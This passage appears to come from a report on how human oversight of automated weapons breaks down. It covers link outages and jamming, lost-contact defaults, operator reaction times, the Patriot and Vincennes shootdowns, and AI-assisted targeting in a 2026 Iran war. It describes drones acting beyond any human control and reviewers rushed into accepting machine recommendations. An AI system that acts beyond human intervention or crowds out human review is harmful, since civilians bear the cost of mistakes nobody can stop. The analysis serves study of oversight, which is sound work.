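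average wait = (80 ÷ 90) × 40 minutes ≈ 36 minutes

With a 120-minute orbit and a five-minute pass, the average wait for contact rises to 55 minutes. Real gaps are often longer because the Earth turns beneath the orbit, so on many orbits the satellite never comes into the station's view. If an automated satellite begins a dangerous manoeuvre just after leaving its controllers' view, they may not find out until the next pass. More ground stations shorten the gap, and relays through other satellites can close it. Starlink works continuously because another satellite takes over as each one moves out of view.

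Geostationary satellites also leave gaps in coverage, in fixed areas around the poles. At 78° north, a satellite over the equator is at most about three degrees above the horizon, and beyond about 81° it is below the horizon. FlightGlobal reports that General Atomics, which makes the MQ-9 and Gray Eagle drones, found a limit of roughly 78° in a 2021 test with conventional satellites. Canada, which has land as far north as 83°, wants its drones to fly beyond that limit. General Atomics has since controlled a Gray Eagle through a large network of low-orbit satellites. The company's *Capability Provides Global Coverage That Enables Operations Anywhere in the World* also reports much shorter delays in early tests with an MQ-9A, but gives no figure.

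Commands sent through low-orbit satellites can also take a long time to arrive. *The Extreme Universe Observatory on a Super-Pressure Balloon II* (2025) describes a NASA research balloon that received commands over a slow link through Iridium, a low-orbit network. Each command was limited to 256 bytes and could take several minutes to arrive, though the signal's travel time accounted for only milliseconds of that delay.

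Underwater gliders are designed to operate with gaps in contact. These uncrewed vehicles sink and rise by changing their buoyancy and can stay at sea for months. Xu, Irigoien and Alouini (2024), in *State-of-the-Art Underwater Vehicles and Technologies Enabling Smart Ocean*, note that gliders surface only occasionally to send data and receive new instructions. If a glider surfaced every six hours (an assumed interval), an order would take three hours on average to reach it. At its usual speed, the glider would cover about 5 to 11 km between contacts, so an operator would still know roughly where to look for it.

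### Land radio, fibre and jamming

On land and near the coast, radio signals arrive almost instantly, taking about a tenth of a millisecond to travel 40 km, but hills, buildings and the curve of the Earth block them. A coastal mast 10 to 50 metres high reaches ships about 20 to 40 km away, and a soldier's radio in a city may have a much shorter range. Beyond these ranges, operators need a relay or a satellite.

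An operator can also avoid radio by flying a drone that unreels an optical fibre behind it, as both sides in the war in Ukraine do. Light covers 20 km of fibre in a tenth of a millisecond, and an enemy cannot jam the signal from a distance. However, the fibre limits the drone's range, and if it snags and breaks, the operator permanently loses contact. Tethers give operators real-time control of underwater vehicles with similar drawbacks, and some torpedoes trail a guidance wire for the same reason.

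The table adds travel time and sending time for each medium. It leaves out processing, queueing and gaps in contact. The data rates for the last four links are assumptions.

| Link | Data rate | Travel time | 200-character order | One-megabyte image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underwater sound, 10 km | 10 kbit/s | 6.7 s | 6.8 s | 13 min |
| Underwater light, 100 m | 1 Gbit/s | under 1 ms | under 1 ms | 8 ms |
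| VLF broadcast, 5,000 km | 50 bit/s | 17 ms | 32 s | not practical |
| Geostationary satellite | 1 Mbit/s | 0.24 s | 0.24 s | 8 s |
| Low-orbit satellite, 550 km up | 10 Mbit/s | 4 ms | 4 ms | 0.8 s |
| Land radio, 40 km | 10 Mbit/s | under 1 ms | under 1 ms | 0.8 s |
| Optical fibre, 20 km | 1 Gbit/s | under 1 ms | under 1 ms | 8 ms |

Apart from the two slow undersea links, every medium can deliver an order in a quarter of a second or less. In the air, on land and in space, people are therefore more likely to lose control because the link is down than because signals travel too slowly.

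Jamming is the obvious cause in wartime. A jammer transmits noise on the frequency that a receiver is using. Weak jamming corrupts some messages, so the sender has to repeat them and the effective data rate falls. Strong jamming cuts the link completely, and the delay then lasts until the jammer stops, the drone flies out of its range or the operator finds another frequency. (Jamming is reversible in itself, though a strike by a machine that has lost contact may not be.)

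Operators and jammers keep adapting to each other. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, July 2, 2026* (2026) describes Russian long-range Shahed-type drones operating on a new band of 3,900 to 4,100 megahertz. Almost all of those launched at Kyiv used it, apparently to stay ahead of Ukrainian jamming. Link availability in such a war can change within weeks, and the 50-millisecond delays from civilian test flights are a poor guide to it.

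### Why availability matters more than average delay

Suppose a link has a delay of 0.05 seconds but is down 1% of the time, in outages of 10 minutes. An order sent at a random moment takes about three seconds to arrive on average, but 99 orders in 100 arrive almost at once, and the remaining one waits about five minutes on average. A second link has a steady delay of five seconds and never fails. If orders must arrive within 30 seconds, the second link always delivers them in time, even though it is slower on average. The first link would deliver almost one order in 100 too late.

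An unreliable link compares less favorably in war because outages don't happen at random. Defenders put jammers near the places they are protecting, so an attacking drone is most likely to lose contact as it approaches the target, which is also when its operator would best see a mistake. A link that works 99% of the time over a whole flight could be down for most of the last minute.

Software can often correct for a steady delay. In simulations by Li and colleagues, an underwater vehicle received its position 1.5 seconds late. The average error was 1.06 metres when its software treated the old position as current, and 0.46 metres when the software allowed for the delay. But software cannot correct for an abort order that never arrived. During a gap in contact, the outcome depends on what the machine's designers or commanders told it to do if it received no further orders.

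### The strike on Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, Russian drones attacked a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. A New York Times investigation published in August, summarised in Meduza's *NYT* (2026), found that the drone that killed them was flying in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. The drones had video cameras but no antennas to communicate with an operator. Inside, investigators found small civilian Nvidia computers that cost a few hundred dollars each. One contained terrain images for navigation and code that showed what kinds of object the drone should attack.

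According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), operators sent the drone to a specific gas station, and its software chose the final target. Developers had reportedly trained the software to recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to get around a nearby building and exploded beside it.

If this account is right, the drone was out of contact for its whole flight, and no order could have reached it after launch, however quickly an operator noticed the building. Moffett (2026), in *Faster, not wiser*, describes the group as "completely beyond the control of its operators". Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop.

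The evidence comes from Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators, who are on one side of the war. Reporters photographed the computers in two other drones from the attack, and Nvidia confirmed that the photos showed its product, but the article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians. The missing antennas are the strongest evidence, because a drone without an antenna cannot receive orders by radio, whatever its software does.

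Without a link, no operator could intervene, but a working link might not have saved anyone. An operator would still have had to be watching, recognise the danger within seconds and want to avoid it, and Russian forces had deliberately sent the drones to a gas station in a city.

Its military advantage is that there is no control link to jam or take over, as the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua points out. Both armies had already been using a less extreme version, in which a pilot chooses the target and software completes the attack if the signal fails. In Russian-annexed Crimea, Ukraine is also testing drones that select their own targets.

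### Choosing what happens when contact is lost

Designers can choose from four basic defaults for the machine: continue, hold, return or disarm. Each limits harm differently and gives the enemy a different opportunity.

| Default | What the machine does | If it was already making a mistake | Military cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | Carries on with its mission | The mistake runs its course | Low, since jamming does not stop the attack |
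| Hold | Circles, stops or waits | Harm pauses while fuel or power lasts | Lost time, and the machine is easier to hit |
| Return | Goes back to base or to its last point of contact | Harm stops, unless navigation is the fault | A jammer can turn back the attack, and the route may reveal the base |
| Disarm | Makes its weapon safe or lands somewhere empty | The weapon does no harm, though a crash might | The mission fails, and the enemy may recover the machine |

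Not every machine can use every default; a missile, for example, cannot stop in mid-air. An underwater vehicle can surface to regain contact, but an enemy may then see it. A vehicle can also search for a signal. Cosimo and colleagues cite an earlier trial in Norwegian waters in which underwater vehicles detected that they had lost their link and moved to restore it. For an armed vehicle, such a search would be safest with the weapon disabled until contact returned.

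A force whose drones disarm and land whenever they lose contact would lose the weapons and regularly hand its technology to the enemy. Some of the drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia failed to explode and stayed largely intact, and Ukrainian experts could examine their unencrypted computers.

Commanders have good reason to prefer "continue" as the default. In an invented example, jamming cuts off 60 attacking drones, 5% of which are heading for the wrong target. If all 60 continue, three hit the wrong target and 57 the right one. Disarming them all would prevent the three wrong strikes but give up the 57 intended ones, or 19 for each mistake avoided. Any default that stops an attack also gives the defender an incentive to jam. "Continue" removes that incentive, but it also means that when jamming cuts off the people who might have called off a mistaken attack, the weapon can still carry it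 out.

The designer must also decide how long the machine waits before treating contact as lost. If the limit is one second, a routine switch between satellites could abort a sound mission. If it is 10 minutes, a drone that attacks a new target every two minutes could make five more attacks before its default takes effect. During a gap, the calculation of harm uses this limit instead of the human response time. Commanders have to set the limit before launch, when they know least about how the mission will go.

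The default when contact fails could depend on how far the attack has gone. If a person has identified a fixed target and contact fails a few seconds before impact, continuing carries out a human decision, much as an artillery shell does. The case for continuing is weaker if the gap is long, because civilians may arrive in the meantime, and weakest if the machine has yet to select its target. A workable rule would let a drone finish an attack that a person has recently approved and require it to hold, return or disarm in every other case. Jamming could still defeat some attacks under this rule, but mainly those in which nobody had yet approved a target. The Zaporizhzhia drones, as Ukrainian investigators describe them, would have broken the rule because they selected their final targets while out of human contact.

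## How long people take to notice, understand and decide

The imaginary missile crew took 18 seconds to notice a problem, understand it and decide to abort, then waited six more for a superior's approval. Both figures were guesses. Most real measurements are of car drivers, because partly automated cars sometimes return control to the driver at short notice, and researchers have timed drivers' responses for more than a decade. Drivers are an imperfect stand-in for weapons crews, but few timings for crews have been published.

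### Drivers taking back control

In a typical experiment, a volunteer sits in a driving simulator and reads, watches a video or talks on the phone while the car drives itself. An alarm then signals the volunteer to take over before the car reaches something it cannot handle. The takeover time runs from the alarm to the volunteer's first deliberate steering or braking. The time budget is the time between the alarm and the moment the car would reach the hazard.

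*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on how drivers take over from automated cars. One analysis it cites covers 520 cases and found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, though the averages of individual studies range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In four manufacturers' records of 1,143 takeovers in real cars, the average was 1.14 seconds, perhaps because the drivers were already watching the road. People take longer when nothing is urgent. EE World reports that drivers in an experiment by Eriksson and Stanton needed from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds.

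A crowded scene slows people down. In a study by Körber and colleagues, cited in the review, young drivers with no other task took an average of 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. A phone conversation added less than 0.4 seconds at any traffic level.

Some drivers are much slower than the rest. The review lists the average and standard deviation of drivers' times in 28 experimental conditions. If the times follow a lognormal distribution, as the NRC assumes for reactor crews, the standard deviation of their natural logarithm ranges from 0.26 to 0.56 across the conditions. The low end is close to the NRC's 0.28 for control rooms, and the high end is close to the 0.6 assumed for the missile crew. At 0.56, the slowest 5% of drivers take at least 2.5 times the median time.

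Drivers also hurry when they have less time. In an experiment by Wu and colleagues, drivers took over in an average of 2.07 seconds when given three seconds and 3.47 seconds when given 11. Liang and colleagues conclude that drivers given little time respond quickly but drive worse, so a quick reaction doesn't prove that someone had enough time. Drivers given a very long time may mistake the early request for a false alarm and ignore it.

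### Acting before understanding

Steering or braking shows that a driver has responded, but not how much the driver has understood. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, tested understanding separately by showing 34 people animated clips of motorway traffic lasting between 1 and 20 seconds. After each clip, the participants placed the surrounding cars on a plan of the road and judged how fast each was going relative to their own. They placed the cars more accurately as viewing time increased, up to about 7 to 12 seconds. Their judgements of speed were still improving at 20 seconds.

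In a simulator experiment reported in *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control*, Lu and colleagues returned control to drivers 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a hidden hazard. The drivers needed at least eight seconds to detect it as accurately as people who had been driving all along.

The table combines these results with timings from a simulator study by Gold and colleagues, which Lu and colleagues also cite.

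| Step | What researchers timed | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Looking up from another task after the alarm | 0.5 s | Lu and colleagues |
| Noticing | Checking the mirrors | about 3 s | Lu and colleagues |
| Understanding | Recalling where the other cars are | 7 to 12 s | Lu and colleagues |
| Understanding | Judging their relative speeds | 20 s or more | Lu and colleagues |
| Deciding | First deliberate steering or braking | 2.7 s on average | Liang and colleagues |
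| Authorisation | Nothing, since drivers need no permission | – | – |

These times overlap, so they shouldn't be added together. They suggest that drivers usually act before they fully understand the traffic around them. That is often good enough on a road, because slowing down is usually a safe response to an obstacle. But a crew that has to tell an enemy missile from a returning jet needs to understand the situation before it acts.

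Newer experiments measure the stages separately. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) records when drivers look back at the road, press the button for manual control and consciously take over. How much warning researchers give also depends on what the driver has been doing. People watching videos or sending messages had five seconds in *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time*, while people waking from sleep had 30 seconds in *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*.

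### From drivers to weapons crews

Crews should react faster than drivers in some respects because they train for the task, are on duty and expect trouble. Other differences should slow them down. A driver can look at the road, while a crew usually sees symbols on a screen, produced by software that has already interpreted the sensor data. Several people may have to agree, and an enemy may be trying to deceive them. Aborting an engagement can also be fatal if the incoming missile is real.

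The most important difference is probably that the car in the driving experiments detects when it needs help and alerts the driver. When a weapon system mistakes a friendly jet for a missile, nothing triggers an alarm about the mistake, so the crew has to notice it unprompted, which could take minutes or never happen.

In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) considers it unrealistic to expect operators to stay alert through long periods in which nothing happens. He draws on more than 35 years of work as an engineering psychologist with the US Army's Patriot air-defence system, and recalls a general describing the operators' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic."

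Drivers therefore probably take longer to respond than a crew in a well-rehearsed drill, but less time than a crew facing an ambiguous contact. Real shootdowns are a better guide to how long crews take with ambiguous contacts, although investigators reconstruct them only after something has gone wrong.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot has two main modes. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft within about two weeks.

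The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the jet had begun its descent when Patriot classified it as an anti-radiation (radar-homing) missile flying straight at the battery. The system sent an Identification Friend or Foe challenge and got no reply. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to engage. They fired, killing both airmen.

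Several earlier failures had left the crew with a false picture:

- The jet's identification equipment had a fault that its crew did not know about.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted identification mode.
- Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery.
- The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, when the inquiry thought they should have matched the known threat from Iraq.

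The Army had also trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Yet the inquiry found that if the crew had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. Waiting would then have helped even if nobody had used the time to think, because the system would have had better evidence. The inquiry did not say how long the crew would have had to wait. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American investigation concluded the crew had followed existing procedures.

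Commanders then tried to create a pause, Hawley writes, by keeping Patriot in automatic mode but putting its launchers on standby, so that it could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. Just over a week after the Tornado's loss, the system falsely detected a ballistic missile. *Machine Failing*, a study of how software contributes to military accidents, explains that Patriot radars working close together could produce such "ghost tracks". The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The missile searched for its target, hit a US Navy F/A-18C instead and killed the pilot.

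Hawley gives no timings for this second shootdown. The safeguard left the final step to an officer but did not make clear that his order would fire a missile. He did not realise it would, so a longer pause would have been little use to him.

The episode also shows how authorisation can use up the time available. After the second shootdown, the Air Force required Patriot units to get its specific permission before any engagement. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for this to be practical. The requirement therefore reduced mistaken shots but weakened the defence, because it in effect took Patriot out of combat.

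### Iran Air 655

The crew of the US cruiser Vincennes had more time. On 3 July 1988, the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian military also used. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and fired two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

The table draws on the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), including the endorsement by the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

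| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| Airliner in the air | about 7 minutes |
| Captain's time to decide after learning of the possible threat | less than 5 minutes |
| Airliner about 15 nautical miles away, with correct range and altitude reports up to this point | 06:53:45 UTC |
| First false report that it was descending | 20 to 30 seconds before the decision to fire |
| Order to fire | about 06:54:05 UTC |

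According to *Machine Failing*, four minutes passed between the aircraft's appearance on radar and the decision to fire. That is at least 20 times as long as Lu and colleagues' volunteers needed to grasp the layout of a motorway, so lack of time alone cannot explain the mistake.

The captain could give the aircraft only part of his attention because he was also fighting two groups of boats, watching an Iranian patrol aircraft, directing other ships and dealing with a jammed gun. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, the ship turned sharply to aim another gun, sending loose objects flying through the control room. A sailor checked the flight schedule but missed the airliner, partly because the room was dark, the flight was late and the two airports were in different time zones.

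The crew also had misleading information. An operator picked up an apparent military identification signal, but he had left his equipment pointed at the airport, and the signal may have come from another aircraft. One officer suggested that the contact might be a commercial flight, but nobody else in the control room challenged the F-14 label. The crew then heard a report that the aircraft was descending, although it was climbing.

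The ship's Aegis system had recorded the altitude correctly, but its display did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare successive readings themselves. *Machine Failing* reports that Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the company that built Aegis, had argued for such an indicator years before. The study also describes evidence that the system had given the airliner a new track number without alerting the crew. When the crew asked about the old number, they may have received data on a US Navy aircraft that was landing.

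The crew therefore had minutes to identify the aircraft but less than half a minute to correct the false report that it was descending. Drivers needed close to that long, 20 seconds or more, to judge relative speeds, which people also have to work out from changes over time. An arrow showing that the aircraft was climbing would probably have helped the crew more than an extra minute without one.

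Accounts differ on how much the false report mattered. The chairman, Admiral William Crowe, doubted that it settled the captain's decision and thought that firing was the only prudent course, given what the captain believed. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Crowe himself had first told the public that the airliner was diving and outside its usual corridor, and that the investigation contradicted both claims. Some investigators blamed "scenario fulfillment", people's tendency to fit evidence to an attack they already expect. Later researchers put more weight on information overload and awkward displays.

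### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. It helps explain the loss of the Tornado, because the crew that shot it down had learned to trust a system that was wrong. It does not explain Vincennes, where the crew was wrong about the altitude even though the machine's data was correct. Telling crews to distrust their equipment would therefore prevent some accidents but could cause others.

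Bryant and Smith (2011), in *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, studied how people use imperfect aids to tell friend from enemy. In their first experiment, 24 people played an infantry soldier in a simulation and tried to shoot enemies but not friends. They tended to hold their fire when they had no aid. A handheld tracker that showed the positions of friendly troops led them to shoot fewer friends but made them more willing to shoot in general.

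In the second experiment, also with 24 people, the tracker sometimes showed positions that were 10 seconds out of date. Participants then shot significantly more friends, and warning them about the delay did not solve the problem. This suggests that telling operators about a system's weakness may not be enough. However, the participants may have had little other evidence to go on, so the experiment is not a pure test of automation bias.

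Time pressure may make the bias stronger. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, claims that operators check recommendations less carefully as deadlines shorten, citing a 2004 paper by Cummings.

After 2003, the Army began teaching Patriot crews how to question the system's classifications and added incidents like the two shootdowns to their training. Hawley welcomes these changes but says total training time did not increase substantially, and operators still move to other jobs before they become truly proficient. Similar mistakes continued in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

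### Supervising several machines at once

One person may supervise several drones at once. Researchers in human–robot interaction use two quantities to estimate how many a person can manage. Neglect time is how long a machine can run unattended before its performance becomes unacceptable. Interaction time is how long the supervisor needs to understand what the machine is doing and correct it.

number of systems ≈ neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

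If each drone can run safely for 60 seconds without attention and then needs 15 seconds of it, a supervisor who has just dealt with one drone has time for four others before the first needs attention again. One supervisor can therefore handle at most five drones.

At that limit, the supervisor is busy all the time. If the supervisor needs seven seconds longer than planned to understand each drone's situation, the interaction time rises to 22 seconds and the formula gives 3.7, which in practice means three drones.

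The formula also assumes that the drones need help one after another. Suppose instead that all five raise an alarm at once, each 30 seconds before its point of no return.

| Drone | Supervisor finishes after | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 s | +15 s |
| 2 | 30 s | 0 s |
| 3 | 45 s | −15 s |
| 4 | 60 s | −30 s |
| 5 | 75 s | −45 s |

The supervisor can save at most two drones. In this kind of emergency, the limit is the time window divided by the interaction time, and neglect time no longer matters.

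Such emergencies would be rare if alarms were independent. With a 2% chance that each drone raises an alarm in a given half minute, three or more of the five would do so at once in about one in 13,000 half minutes, or once every four and a half days of continuous operation. But drones often share software, and a single jammer can disrupt a whole group, so all five may need help at the same moment even if each one rarely fails.

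To handle simultaneous alarms, a commander has to assign fewer drones to each supervisor, keep a second supervisor in reserve, or make the drones hold fire until someone can attend to them. Holding fire probably has the fewest drawbacks when the drones are attacking, because the supervisor doesn't lose time to intervene while they wait. It is much harder to justify when the drones are defending people against incoming missiles.

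### A five-second minimum

Jacqueline Viteznik, a policy analyst at ARI, proposed in 2026 that the US Congress pass a law guaranteeing people time to review a machine's recommendation to use lethal force. ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* argues for at least five seconds between the recommendation and the engagement. Current US policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but sets no minimum time, so an operator who only glances at a recommendation could satisfy it.

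The rule would cover attacks on people and on platforms such as ships and vehicles. It would exempt defences against incoming munitions, such as Trophy, which protects armoured vehicles from rockets and missiles within milliseconds. Operational commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress. Viteznik presents five seconds as a minimum, and commanders could require more where there are many civilians or the target is ambiguous.

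Her evidence is weaker than it looks. She puts the minimum for basic awareness at about three seconds and says that gains diminish after about seven, citing Lu and colleagues. But in their experiment, people's grasp of the layout improved up to 7 to 12 seconds, and their judgment of speed up to 20. The three-second figure resembles the overall minimum in their pilot study, in which seven people said when they felt ready to take over. Twelve seconds was generally enough for them.

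For an upper limit, Viteznik cites Bryant and Smith's finding that a 10-second delay made identification worse. The delay was in the tracker's data, so participants were working with old positions. The finding doesn't show whether 10 extra seconds with current information would have made identification worse.

She also says the Patriot operator in the Tornado case had less than 10 seconds. The British inquiry put the time at about one minute, and *Patriot Wars*, which ARI cites for the shorter figure, does not contain it. The longer time weakens her use of the case, because a crew with about 60 seconds had far more than the proposed minimum.

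The exemptions create another difficulty. The table shows how the rule applies to the four shootdowns described so far, based on what people or machines believed each target was.

| Shootdown | Believed target | Would the rule apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | Fighter aircraft | Possibly, but the captain had minutes |
| Tornado, 2003 | Anti-radiation missile | Probably exempt |
| F/A-18C, 2003 | Ballistic missile | Probably exempt |
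| Super Hornet, 2024 | Anti-ship cruise missile | Probably exempt |

In three of the four cases, the crew or its system mistook the target for an incoming missile, so the mistake itself would have triggered the exemption. Congress could narrow the exemption to named systems such as Trophy, but a defence like Patriot would then have to wait even when the missile was real. A short delay might have helped most in the F/A-18C case, where a five-second countdown after the order to ready the launchers could have shown the officer that he was about to fire.

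Viteznik acknowledges the objection that a delay would give an advantage to enemies whose weapons fire at machine speed. She replies that US forces already operate with delays in their data links, and that Aegis and Patriot leave their operators at least a few seconds. The disadvantage depends on the target. An aircraft approaching as fast as Iran Air 655 would come about half a nautical mile closer in five seconds, which matters little when it is 15 miles away, and a parked vehicle would not move. Between two groups of armed drones at close range, however, five seconds could decide the fight, and commanders would probably ask for waivers in those battles.

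The opposite objection is that five seconds is too short to understand anything. ARI itself writes that an operator with 10 seconds or less cannot properly assess and override a recommendation, and calls time "a necessary but insufficient condition" for oversight. The time budgets suggested for drivers are also longer than five seconds, averaging 8.65 seconds across ten studies in Liang and colleagues' review, even though those drivers mostly just had to avoid an obstacle.

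In an illustrative case, operators take a median of 10 seconds to understand and judge a recommendation, and their times follow a lognormal distribution with a log standard deviation of 0.6. Only about one in eight would finish within five seconds, and nine in ten would finish within about 22 seconds.

A five-second minimum could still let an operator catch an obvious error, such as a target marked on top of a hospital, and would stop a machine from firing the instant it made a recommendation. But the research gives no particular reason to choose five seconds, and Liang and colleagues argue that no fixed time budget suits every driver and situation. Militaries could instead time their own crews on realistic and deliberately misleading cases, then set a minimum review time for each type of attack that is long enough for most of those crews. For a strike on a building that has stood for years,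 waiting even several minutes would usually put the attacker at very little disadvantage.

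## How many machine actions fit into one human decision

Even a generous review time fails if decisions arrive faster than people can make them. The tempo ratio compares tempo, the rate at which machines produce new actions, with human speed:

tempo ratio = time for one human decision ÷ time between machine actions

The Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* contrasts the Gatling gun of the American Civil War, which fired 300 rounds a minute, with the rifled musket, which fired three. If an officer needs 30 seconds to decide on a ceasefire and get the order through, a musket fires once or twice in that time and a Gatling gun fires 150 times.

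A fast weapon leaves less time for a single decision. *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills* (Katola, 2026) reports that faster Russian drones can cut the reaction time of Ukraine's mobile gun crews from about a minute to as little as six seconds. The crew still faces one drone and one choice, whereas in a fast exchange each action provokes another, so the situation changes while people are still thinking about it.

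### When two systems answer each other

Suppose two hostile automated systems each take two seconds to answer the other's last move. If a person needed 30 seconds to notice, decide and get an order through, the systems would make fifteen moves between them before the first order arrived.

The harm done by fifteen moves depends on whether each reply is stronger or weaker than the move it answers. The table shows both cases, with the opening incident counted as 1 and each reply 20% stronger or weaker than the move before it. All the figures are assumptions.

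| Time since the incident | Moves | Strength if replies grow by 20% | Strength if replies shrink by 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 s | 6 | 3 | 0.26 |
| 30 s | 15 | 15 | 0.04 |
| 60 s | 30 | 237 | 0.001 |

An exchange in which each reply is weaker than the last dies out before anyone intervenes, so it does little damage even when many machine actions fit into one human decision. If the replies grow stronger instead, a person who takes a minute to intervene faces a clash about 15 times as intense as it was at 30 seconds.

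Some orders also go out of date faster than others. An order to stop firing still makes sense after any number of moves, but an order to fire only at the northern battery may not, because that battery may have stopped shooting 20 seconds ago. People supervising an exchange this fast can realistically stop their own side's system but not direct what it does.

A system that reacts to a launch can fire back before the missile lands. If two sides take turns launching every two seconds and each missile flies for 30 seconds, they could have fifteen in the air before the first one lands, provided their launchers hold that many.

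### Targeting as a queue

Targeting software usually recommends a strike and then waits for a person. The recommendations form a queue, and the time for each one depends on how many people share the work:

time per recommendation = reviewers × 3,600 seconds ÷ recommendations per hour

If the software produces 600 recommendations an hour and five reviewers share them, each reviewer has 30 seconds per recommendation, with no breaks. If a proper check takes 40 seconds, the five reviewers can check only 450 an hour, and the backlog grows by 150 an hour. After two hours, 300 recommendations are waiting, and a new one will wait 40 minutes to be checked.

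The commander can add two reviewers, let the backlog grow or accept quicker checks. A backlog does no harm if the targets are buildings, but a mobile missile launcher will have left after 40 minutes, so the commander is under pressure to accept quicker checks. A person must still approve each strike, but a hurried reviewer is more likely to accept the machine's recommendation.

### Iran

The US military's main targeting software is the Maven Smart System. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that AI models mark possible targets in satellite images and drone video. A user can select one, compare the available weapons and order the strike without leaving the program. CSIS credits this with a tenfold increase in the number of targets US forces can strike in a day. An unnamed official quoted in a book by the journalist Katrina Manson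 attributes a further fivefold gain in speed to language models.

In a widely repeated comparison, *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that an Army targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven in exercises matched the performance of a cell with more than 2,000 staff in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Army leaders then hoped to reach 1,000 decisions an hour, counting targets both chosen and dismissed. If all 20 people did nothing but review, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time.

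It is unclear whether anyone has reached that rate. Vision of Humanity, a website on peace research, suggests that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, "seemingly confirmed" it during the war with Iran. But Cooper gave no hourly figure in the statement quoted in *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026). He said that AI could cut processes from hours or days to seconds, and that humans would always make the final decision to shoot.

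The strike counts are firmer. CSIS puts the number of targets struck in the first 24 hours of the war at more than 1,000, or one every 86 seconds. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* reports that Central Command counted more than 13,000 in 38 days, an average of about one every four minutes. Al-Monitor (2026) cites a CSIS estimate of 300 to 500 a day once the campaign had settled down.

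None of these figures measures how long people spent reviewing targets. Central Command had reviewed targets before the war began, so its staff may have spent days on some of the targets hit in the first hours. Reports differ on the software's role. CSIS writes that Maven helped to strike the first 1,000 targets, while The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude, an Anthropic language model built into Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Neither report gives the number of reviewers or the time they spent.

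Speed can also help people intervene. According to the Washington Institute, Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who leads Air Force Special Operations Command, said that AI cut the time to get threat intelligence into the cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. This leaves the crew more time to think.

Sources disagree about whether faster targeting is less rigorous. CSIS argues that Maven can speed up decisions without sacrificing rigour. But Tech Brew reports that in US military tests from 2024 or earlier, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Air Force Times adds that Maven's rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that Maven had made targeting more accurate or less harmful.

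If 40% of the 600 recommendations an hour in the example were wrong, the five reviewers together would have to catch four errors a minute. The real error rate is probably lower, since the tests measured object recognition and not finished recommendations, and CSIS says the system has improved dramatically since 2024.

### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, 28 February 2026, a missile hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. Estimates of the dead range from about 120 children (The Decoder) to 168 children and 14 teachers (Iranian state media, cited in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*). US investigators thought American forces were likely responsible, but the military had not officially accepted responsibility by September.

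The building had once belonged to an Iranian naval facility. According to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times report, an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and flagged them in a digital tool that was not connected to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated its entry in that database. US doctrine includes an optional check of whether the underlying intelligence is accurate, and it is unclear whether anyone carried it out.

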